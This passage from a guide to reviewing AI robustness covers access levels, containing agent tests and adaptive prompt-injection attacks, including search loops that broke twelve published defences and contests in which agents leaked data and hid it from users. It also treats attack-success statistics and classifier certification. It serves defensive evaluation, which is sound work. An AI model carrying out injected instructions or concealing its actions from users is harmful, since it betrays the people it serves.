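Hurel and colleagues repeat several of Casper and colleagues' reasons for not relying on black-box access alone. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choices reflect their own habits, so a team that works in English may never try Welsh. They can also misjudge why the system behaved as it did, because they can't see how it works.

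The third problem is that a reviewer who sees only the system's replies may not be able to tell why an attack failed. Suppose a reviewer sends 2,000 hostile requests to the retailer's chatbot and gets 2,000 refusals. The model may be hard to jailbreak. Or a filter may have recognised a phrase that the reviewer used every time, in which case a real attacker could get through by rewording it. Or the provider may have flagged the reviewer's account after the tenth request and refused everything that followed. The replies can look identical in all three cases, but the reviewer could use the filter's log to tell which explanation is right.

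A successful attack is good evidence of a weakness, whatever access the reviewer had. If the reviewer gets a chatbot to give a barred answer from an ordinary browser, nobody needs to see the parameters to confirm the weakness. Black-box access is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for concluding that a system has few of them. When a black-box review finds nothing, it should conclude only that the system withstood the methods the reviewer used, in the number of attempts and the time spent.

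Hurel and colleagues define three levels of access, pairing black-box, grey-box and white-box access to the model with progressively fuller documents. But an owner can grant access to the model and to documents separately. The email assistant's reviewer needs thorough access to permissions, settings and logs, but little access to the model's internals. The consultancy couldn't provide the parameters anyway, because it rents the model from another company. Under the last requirement Owotogbe and colleagues added, the reviewer should state how such a gap limits the conclusion.

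The reviewer should have at least the access that likely attackers have. For example, a malware detector's maker has little reason to withhold the model file from a reviewer when every customer already has it. Often the reviewer should get more access than attackers have, because attackers may have months to work and the reviewer has two weeks. Reading a filter's rules on the first day can save a week of guessing. If an attack depends on that extra access, the reviewer has to say so and check whether an outsider could discover the same thing.

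### The developer's worry about leaks

Developers of leading models have a serious reason to limit access, because a stolen model can cost its developer a large investment. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

RUSI's report tries to match each kind of access to its risks. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies and evaluation organisations, and held three workshops in late 2025. They found that every kind of access carries some risk. Permission to change a model's internals was the most dangerous, since someone could use it to install a backdoor or remove safety training. Sending queries and reading evaluation results carried the lowest overall risk, although queries can still help a thief extract the model.

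The ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative. Google supported the project. The experts considered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of the report's examples of leaks and theft involve customers, employees or suppliers, not evaluators. They show what could go wrong when a reviewer gets access, but not how often it does.

Refusing access can also make a review much less useful to a buyer, because the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the model itself resisted an attack or a filter happened to block it. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But the code doesn't define "sufficient", so the parties have to agree on what it means. It helps if the reviewer states which question each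 item of access is needed to answer. If the reviewer could answer it as well from a log as from the model's parameters, the developer can supply the log.

When the reviewer needs sensitive material, the developer can usually give access to it without handing over a copy. Hurel and colleagues suggest secure environments from which nobody can export files, login details that expire automatically, and a check of the reviewer's security before work begins. They also recommend that sessions be recorded and that contracts require reviewers to destroy data afterwards. They assign the technical controls to developers, and most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides.

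Recording every session can let a developer watch the tests as they happen, learn the reviewer's methods and block those particular attacks before the review ends. The contract should address this risk. One solution is to have someone outside the product team hold the recordings and open them only if there is evidence of a leak. The reviewer's own files also need protection, since a list of working attacks is valuable to criminals. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high.

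For smaller owners, the most sensitive material is often their customers' data. The consultancy can avoid much of the problem by filling a test copy of its folders with invented client files.

### Keeping the test away from outsiders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Those tests measured how well models could hack, but a robustness review of an agent carries a similar danger, because the reviewer deliberately gets the agent to misbehave. If the agent has real permissions, that misbehaviour can do real harm. For example, if the reviewer persuades the email assistant to send a real client's file to a stranger's real address, the test itself leaks the file.

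The reviewer and the owner can reduce this danger with some ordinary precautions:

- They work on a separate copy of the system, with invented data and no passwords or keys that work anywhere else.
- They block all outgoing connections at the network, apart from a short list of addresses that the reviewer controls. An instruction telling the model to stay inside the test is no substitute, because the review is testing whether the model obeys instructions.
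- They use only web and email addresses that the reviewer owns. An address that someone made up for a test may belong to a real person.
- Before the agent starts, an engineer tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment. If the engineer succeeds, the agent might too.
- Someone who isn't running the attacks watches the traffic and can cut the connection at once.
- They agree beforehand whom they will call, and how quickly, if the test reaches an outsider.

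If another company hosts the model, the owner should get that company's written permission as well. Otherwise the host may treat the review as a real attack and suspend the account.

Tests of classifiers can also harm people. Some of the marked brackets that the reviewer puts in front of the factory's camera will be cracked, and the classifier may pass them. Someone has to number the test brackets, count them back in and destroy them, so that none ends up in a car. The reviewer needs live malware to test the malware detector, and should keep it on machines with no connection to any other network.

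A sealed copy is safer to test than the live system but may differ from it. For example, its mail server might strip out hidden text that the real one lets through. The reviewer should therefore list the known differences and then run a few harmless checks on the live system, such as an email designed to make the assistant send a dummy file to the reviewer's own mailbox.

### A one-page scope for the email assistant

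The consultancy and a security firm might agree on the scope below. The figures are invented, and another owner would need to adjust them.

| Item | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | An outsider who can only send email to the consultancy cannot get the assistant to send a client's file, or anything from it, outside the firm. One success within the limits below defeats the claim. |
| System | The version and settings that both sides record on the first day. If either changes, the reviewer repeats the affected tests. |
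| Attacker | Someone with any number of mailboxes and the product's public documentation, who sees only what the assistant sends out. The reviewer may send 2,000 emails over ten working days. |
| Training data and suppliers | The reviewer reads all the examples used for fine-tuning, checks who could edit them, and lists every outside component. |
| Model | The reviewer sends queries directly to the hosted model, without the consultancy's filters. |
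| Safeguards | The reviewer tests each filter alone and all of them together, using a copy in which an engineer can switch them off. |
| Application | The reviewer checks every folder the assistant can open and every way information can leave, including links in summaries. |
| Logging and response | The reviewer runs one attack on the test copy, with its alerts going to the security staff, who don't know the date. They then try to reconstruct it from the logs. |
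| People | The reviewer mixes ten hostile requests into a day's approvals and times one emergency shutdown. |
| Access | Configuration files, source code, permission lists, filter logs, two staff accounts and interviews with five employees. All access ends automatically on the last day. |
| Left out | Poisoning of the host's original training data, theft of the model from the host, and attacks by staff. The reviewer's report will say that its conclusion does not cover these. |
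| Containment | Invented client files, a separate mail server, and outgoing connections only to the reviewer's addresses. The host has given written permission. Three final checks on the live system use a dummy file. |
| Stopping | Either side may halt the test at any time. If any message reaches an outsider, the test stops and the consultancy's head of security phones that person within an hour. |

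## Testing with attackers who adapt

Under the consultancy's scope, the reviewer can send 2,000 hostile emails in ten working days. The reviewer could take a published collection of prompt injections, send each one once and count how many work. This is a static test, and it shows whether the assistant resists published attacks. An attacker who wants the client files will study each failure and try something else. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when someone designs it against a particular defence and revises it based on how the defence responds.

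### Why a fixed list is only a first filter

By the time a reviewer uses published attacks, the developer has often seen them and trained the model or tuned a filter on them, so a good score may mean only that the system recognises those attacks. Leading models increasingly resist known static attacks, which CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes as a key challenge for benchmarking.

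Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports both kinds of test on the same open-weight model. In the static test, Reflection planted one fixed message in the emails and other content that the model read. The attack succeeded in 3.1% of 949 trials, and in 0.3% once Reflection added a short warning to the model's instructions. Reflection also hired the security company Gray Swan, whose automated attacker, Shade, could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single attempts still rarely worked, but with repeated attempts Shade could succeed in most scenarios for prompt injection and several other harms. The two tests used different scenarios and software, so the comparison is rough.

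A static test is still worth running first because it is cheap and quick. If old attacks work, the owner can fix the system before paying experts to attack it.

### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reported breaking 12 defences for language models. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four families of attack, which all follow the same loop: propose some attacks, score how close each comes to succeeding, keep the promising ones and use them to write the next batch.

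- Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to calculate which changes of wording would help most. The researchers consider them unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model by rewarding attempts that score well.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, again and again.
- Human red-teaming drew on more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

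The researchers tested each defence only with the attacks they thought most likely to work. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences.

Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of the static attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded against these two defences, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third defence, RPO, failed against 98% of reinforcement learning attacks.

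Another three defences train the model on known attacks. Static attacks beat one of these, MetaSecAlign, 2% of the time, while the search beat it 96% of the time. Four more are filters designed to recognise attacks. The search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The last two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. One of them, MELON, failed 76% of the time when the search program had no information about it, and 95% of the time once the researchers gave the program a description of how MELON worked.

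The results also depend on the model behind the defence. The table shows the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which each attack succeeded against two of the four models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
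| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defence, GPT-5 Mini got a perfect score on the static test, but the search broke it in three of four scenarios. Part of the gap comes from the number of tries, since the static test used a single template while the search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. This difference is fair for a public chatbot, because a real attacker also gets many tries.

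People did better than the search program. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the contestants together broke all of them, while the search broke 69%. The best contestant who tried them all broke 75%. The comparison favours the contestants as a group, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once.

An important limit of the experiment is that it didn't measure the resources an attack requires, apart from the number of queries. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had ample computing power, and they say they aimed to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Where the search succeeded, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The search also received the system's response to each query.

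An attacker can easily send 110 messages to the retailer's chatbot and read every reply. Someone attacking the email assistant can send 110 emails but usually gets nothing back. A supplier who gets 50 tries a year at the inspection classifier would need more than two years to make 110 attempts, and would learn little from each. A defence that fails in this experiment may therefore still be useful on a system with little exposure, provided attackers can't practise on a copy.

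The researchers left out designs in which an agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text. Injected text can't add a step to such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the researchers' scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, but they support the advice to limit what the email assistant can do rather than rely on a filter.

### A public competition against 13 models

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a public contest with support from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI laboratories. Contestants planted hostile text in an email, file or web page that an agent would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the 464 contestants successfully attacked each of the 13 models at least once.

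The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks. A chat is a single try against one model, and a submission is a try that the contestant sent for scoring. The successes make up 3.2% of chats but 12.8% of submissions. The paper uses chats for its success rates, which is the better choice because contestants submitted only about a quarter of their tries, and chose which ones after seeing how the agent had responded.

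By that measure, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look worse when counted by scenario. Contestants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that the main results cover, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. An owner who read only the 0.5% figure might not expect attackers to succeed in about a third of the scenarios.

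In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of tries but hid it in only about half of those. The consultancy would count a leaked file as a failure whether or not the assistant mentioned it.

The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that people develop against stronger models are therefore a risk to weaker ones, and a reviewer can make a static test more demanding by including them.

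"Upper bound" is too strong a term for the rates Dziemian and colleagues report for how vulnerable agents are to a single injection. The rates average the efforts of experts and beginners, and about 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average. Dziemian and colleagues use the term because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked vendors to turn off their filters.

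Reflection lists further rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The published ranking covers models from 2025, so it shouldn't guide a purchase now.

### The order of work

After the static test, the reviewer runs an automated search, then brings in skilled people who know how the defence works, and finally retests once the owner has fixed what they found.

Automated attackers have improved since Nasr and colleagues' experiment. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished the user's task. When trained against only one defender, the attacker had tended to settle on a narrow style of attack. On the scenarios from Gray Swan's contest, GPT-Red found more working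 attacks against GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train a newer model, GPT-5.6. When the team replayed the contest's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none worked. When GPT-Red made new attacks on the same scenarios, fewer than 4% succeeded. That is a good result, but a static test alone would have missed the successful attacks. OpenAI also ran the test itself and had trained GPT-5.6 against the same attacker, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

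Automated attackers can also practise where the system's owner can't see them. GPT-Red tested messages on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real one to order an item costing over $100 and offer it for 50 cents. Limiting queries to the live system is weak protection if attackers can build a reasonably accurate simulation of it.

Testing still needs human attackers because a search program tries only the kinds of attack it is set up to try. GPT-Red could alter only one piece of the content the defending agent read. Wallace and colleagues accept that humans may find kinds of attack their program never tried, much as the marketplace's red team found the photograph swap. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of any defence in the system.

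In the retest, the reviewer reruns the attacks that worked, to check that the owner's fix stops them, and then looks for new attacks aimed at the fix. In a smaller training experiment by Wallace and colleagues, with a different attacking model, the attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist its current method, then recovered as the attacker found another. A retest that only reruns the old attacks would miss that recovery.

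The reviewer should also check that the fixed system still does its job, because few owners would keep a fix for long if it made the system much less useful. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, a filter from the company Protect AI cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

For the email assistant, the reviewer might use 200 of the 2,000 emails for known attacks, 1,200 for eight automated searches of 150 emails each, and 600 for attacks that people write. Nasr and colleagues' search mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so eight searches from different starting points should find more than a single long search would. During the searches, the reviewer can watch the test copy's logs to see how close each attempt came. The reviewer then sends each finished attack from an ordinary outside mailbox to check that it works without access to the logs. The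 retest needs its own allowance of emails.

The balance between automated and hands-on testing depends on how exposed the system is. The malware detector's reviewer can run millions of automated attempts against the model file, as its attackers can. For the inspection classifier, the reviewer might search for an attack on a copy of the model, then make a few dozen brackets with the attack's markings to see whether it still works under the real camera and lighting.

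### Standard attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers largely agree on a set of standard attacks. One of the best known, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the model's parameters to work out how to change each pixel so that the model moves towards a wrong answer. It changes the image in many small steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning, so a tester can't weaken it by choosing poor settings.

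RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare models trained to resist altered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 such models for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and 30 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. These counts are for a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the same 8 brightness steps per pixel as in the marketplace's claim, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

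Even these specially trained models fail often. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives CIFAR-10 figures from March 2026. One model classifies 88.74% of unaltered photographs correctly, but only 66.10% under attack. Another scores 93.69% on unaltered photographs and 63.89% under attack. On ImageNet, eleven classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) got between 38.8% and 53.6% right under AutoAttack. Spotting knives is a different task, but an auditor should look carefully at a claim of 95%.

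A model's score depends on which attack is used to test it. The same eleven classifiers scored between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points higher against PGD than against AutoAttack, so a developer who reports only the PGD score makes the model look more robust than it is.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Some defences disrupt the calculation that gradient attacks rely on without making the model harder to fool, a problem called gradient masking. *Auto-ART* includes an automatic check that detected 11 of 12 known cases. If a reviewer suspects masking, the next step is to write an attack that works around the disrupted part, which again requires someone who understands the defence.

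A leaderboard score also covers only one way of limiting an attacker's changes. An attacker might change every pixel slightly or a few pixels a lot, and a model trained against one may be weak against the other. In *Auto-ART*'s tests, the worst gap between different types of change averaged 23.5 points. Pixel limits don't apply to the malware detector. An attacker can add any amount of material to a file as long as the program still runs, so the detector's reviewer needs attacks that follow that rule.

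### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Even a strong attack can miss a change to an image that would have fooled the classifier. Certified robustness relies instead on a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image.

Take a toy knife detector that looks at only three pixels, with brightness values a, b and c. It computes

score = 0.5a − 0.3b + 0.2c − 40

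and flags the photograph if the score is above zero. For a photograph with a = 120, b = 40 and c = 20, the score is 12. A seller who may change each pixel by up to 8 steps does best by darkening a and c and brightening b. That lowers the score by 8 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 8, which leaves 4, so the detector still flags the photograph. No other change within the limit lowers the score further, so the photograph is certified at 8 steps. At 13 steps the score could fall to −1, and the knife would get through.

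A real network has too many interacting parts for such a simple sum. Certification programs instead calculate a cautious bound on how far the score could fall. If the bound is too cautious, the program can't certify an image even though no attack on it exists. Suppose AutoAttack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 knife photographs, and a program certifies 450 others as correctly flagged. The remaining 250 are undecided, so the classifier's true accuracy within the limit is between 45% and 70%.

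Another method, randomised smoothing, works with larger models. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability at least p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer can't change while the total alteration is smaller than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the total alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is about 0.32. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, that changes each value by only about 1.5 steps out of 255. The guarantee is also statistical, because the tester must estimate p from a sample of noisy copies.

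A certificate covers only changes within its limit. An 8-step proof does not apply if a seller alters one pixel by 9 steps, rotates the photograph, sticks tape on the blade or uploads a video. The certificate shows that the answer will stay the same within that limit, but the answer may still be wrong. It also applies only to the images that the tester checked, so it does not cover next month's listings.

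Certificates of this kind don't carry over well to prompt injection. An attacker can replace the whole text of an email, so a useful proof can't assume that the changes are small.

### How tests go wrong

Zero successful attacks may mean that the system is robust, or that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two earlier methods for training automated attackers found no successful attacks against leading models. Because they never succeeded, they never received a reward to learn from. A simple way to check for a weak attacker is to run the same attack on a version of the system without the defence, or on an older model with known weaknesses. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended system is almost no evidence that the system is robust.

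Differences between the test environment and the product can also change the result. When Reflection added its short warning to the instructions of another open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate of the fixed attack fell from 32.5% to 5.2%. If a product's instructions included that warning, a reviewer who tested the model without them could report about six times the product's actual rate. Other differences make the product look safer than it is, for example when the test copy's mail server strips out hidden text that the real server would let through.

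Testers who run thousands of attacks usually have a program decide which ones worked, and the program makes mistakes. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of prompt-injection tests for agents, a language model classified 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a fixed rule classified 15.4% as successful. Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which earned a high score without showing anything about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. A reviewer should do the same and also read a sample of the failures, because a judge that misses successes makes the system look safer than it is.

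A correct score can be credited to the wrong part of the system. *ACEA* (2026), which pits attacking programs against defences, describes a defence that scored perfectly over 30 rounds without blocking anything, because the model behind it refused every attack unaided. If the owner switches to a weaker model and relies on that defence, the attacks may start to work. Reflection found a similar problem with Nemotron 3 Ultra, and attributes its low attack success rate partly to the model completing few tasks of any kind.

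Some tests stop as soon as one attack works. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) removes each model from the test once an attack extracts its secret, so later techniques are tried only on models that resisted the earlier ones. This method counts leaking models efficiently, but it is poor for comparing techniques because the later ones are tried on harder targets. It also doesn't reveal how many other weaknesses a leaking model has.

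One leaked file defeats the claim under the email assistant's scope, but the reviewer would do better to use the remaining emails to look for different routes than to stop and report a failure. If the reviewer stopped, the consultancy would fix that one route and might assume that the problem was solved. The reviewer should also record how many attempts and expert hours each route took.

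## Measuring the results

After the tests, the reviewer has to turn the log of attempts into figures that other people can use. The most common figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Two reviewers can calculate very different rates from the same log, depending on what they count.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attempt can be a single message, a whole conversation, or an automated search that sends 150 messages. Testers usually group attempts into scenarios, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user wants a summary of the inbox while the attacker wants a client's file. Testers can then report the share of attempts that worked, or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

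These two figures can differ widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, a rate of 0.07%, but they were in different scenarios, so the rate by scenario was 14%. Against another Anthropic model, Opus 5, five attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower rate by attempt but the higher rate by scenario. Neither difference means much, because two successes in 2,800 independent attempts are compatible with any true rate from about 0.01% to 0.26%.

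An average success rate can hide one attack that always works. Suppose a reviewer tries 100 different attacks ten times each, and ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The average is 1% whether ten attacks worked once each or one attack worked every time. The reviewer should report the best attack's rate next to the average, but should first run that attack again, because the highest of 100 rates is partly due to luck.

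Averages can mix trivial harm with serious harm too. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The attacker had five goals, which the agent carried out 57% of the time on average. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. An owner who saw only the average would not learn that file theft had a low success rate but would do great damage, or that getting the agent to run a malicious program was both damaging and frequently successful.

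People can also disagree about what counts as a success. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to try to make Fable 5.1 write attacks on known software flaws, and the testers reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic rejected one because the model had only found and repaired a flaw, which Anthropic's rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the work into harmless-looking requests. Four of those ended in a working attack, but only after a weaker model had supplied the missing pieces. The number of successes is therefore ten if the model only has to give useful material, four if it has to contribute to a working attack, and zero if it has to produce the whole attack alone.

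SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a similar argument about an earlier model, in which a hacker claimed a jailbreak and Anthropic denied it was one. The developer gains from a narrow definition of a jailbreak and the hacker from a broad one, so the system's owner and the reviewer should write down their definition before testing starts.

### The chance of success in repeated attempts

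Most attackers can try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the chance is 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

CAISI tried each of its attacks 25 times because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25 attempts. It would have been nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success.

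The formula overestimates the risk here because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If attacks always succeed in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after 25. Real scenarios are less extreme, but attacks on the easy ones succeed early, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

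Some repeated attempts don't improve an attacker's chance of success. The malware detector gives the same verdict each time it scans an unchanged file, so 1,000 scans of that file count as one attempt. An owner who bans an account after ten failures also makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

The formula can instead underestimate an attacker who learns from failures, because the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. If the first attempts all fail, p looks like zero and the formula predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. Yet Nasr and colleagues' search program broke GPT-5 Mini in three of four scenarios where fixed attacks had never worked.

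A reviewer should therefore measure the success rate at the number of attempts a real attacker could make, and let the test attacker learn as much between attempts as the real one could. The formula gives a rough estimate when that test isn't feasible.

### Published figures for recent models

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared AI developers' safety documents and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection rates for one attempt and for many, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google gave none.

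The figures below come from Anthropic's September 2026 document. Gray Swan ran the test, using attacks that had worked well against several models in its public contests. Each figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
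| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes a lower rate for Opus 5 from July, 2.0% within 15 attempts. Between July and September, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports and began running the test with some of its filters switched on. A buyer therefore can't directly compare one model's July figure with another's September figure.

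In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering many developers' models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, slightly more often against Anthropic's models, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan also works for developers, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

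Anthropic also tested its models against Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with an extra filter |
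|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but less safe against the stronger one, so the success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model. The extra filter, which looks for hidden instructions before the model acts on them, stopped most attempts against Fable 5.1 but protected only two more scenarios, so it helps considerably against an attacker who gets one try but very little against one who gets 200.

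These high rates don't mean that most attacks on coding agents succeed. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually know their target less well and risk being caught with each attempt.

The rates for Fable 5.1 also partly reflect another model's behavior. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. The stronger Shade succeeded only through Opus 4.8, and never on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the filter had diverted the requests it flagged. Outside testers had the same difficulty with Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that they couldn't fully evaluate the model because some of their prompts were refused or passed to Opus 4.8.

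In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate of attacks depended on who supplied the hostile text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks by the user succeeded about 0.05% of the time and attacks hidden in other content 3.77% of the time. Averaging the two equally would give about 1.9% and hide this difference. Both rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability that a customer will suffer a breach.

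### What no successes prove

Suppose 300 attempts all fail. The true success rate may still be above zero, since an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail 300 times in a row. To see how high the rate could plausibly be, the reviewer finds the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the answer is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is called the 95% upper limit. It is 1% after 300 failed attempts and drops below 0.1% after about 3,000.

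If the true rate is at that limit, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the reviewer did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A few hundred failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand attack when anyone can query it thousands of times a day.

The calculation is also valid only if the attempts are independent. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a web-browsing agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. None succeeded when the model's strongest safeguards were on. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of about 0.27% on the success rate. But if the ten attempts in a scenario tend to end the same way, they provide little more evidence than 110 independent attempts would, and the limit is closer to 2.7%.

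The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. The attacks in the browser test came from earlier work on a different model, Opus 4.7, so neither limit applies to an attacker who works directly on Fable 5.1. In CAISI's study, the strongest existing attack on its agent succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the agent's tasks and tried them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. Even if the old attacks had failed 3,000 times in a row, the resulting 0.1% limit would not have applied to the new one.

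In an adaptive search, each message depends on the replies to earlier ones, so the reviewer can count each complete search, rather than each message, as one attempt. If all eight of the searches planned for the email assistant fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 31% per search. This figure comes from the full equation, because the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for such a small n. Reporting the eight searches as 1,200 failed emails would make the result sound more reassuring than it is.

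A test with no successful attacks doesn't prove that a system is secure. In July 2026, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With a sample of that size, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven of 110 scenarios with the safeguards off and in none with the strongest safeguards on. Much of the protection therefore comes from the safeguards, and an owner who builds a product on the model without them shouldn't expect a zero.

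### Expert time

Reviewers can also measure how long skilled people take to find a working attack. This measure suits universal jailbreaks because once someone has one, the success rate for barred requests is high, and reviewers still need to know how hard it was to find.

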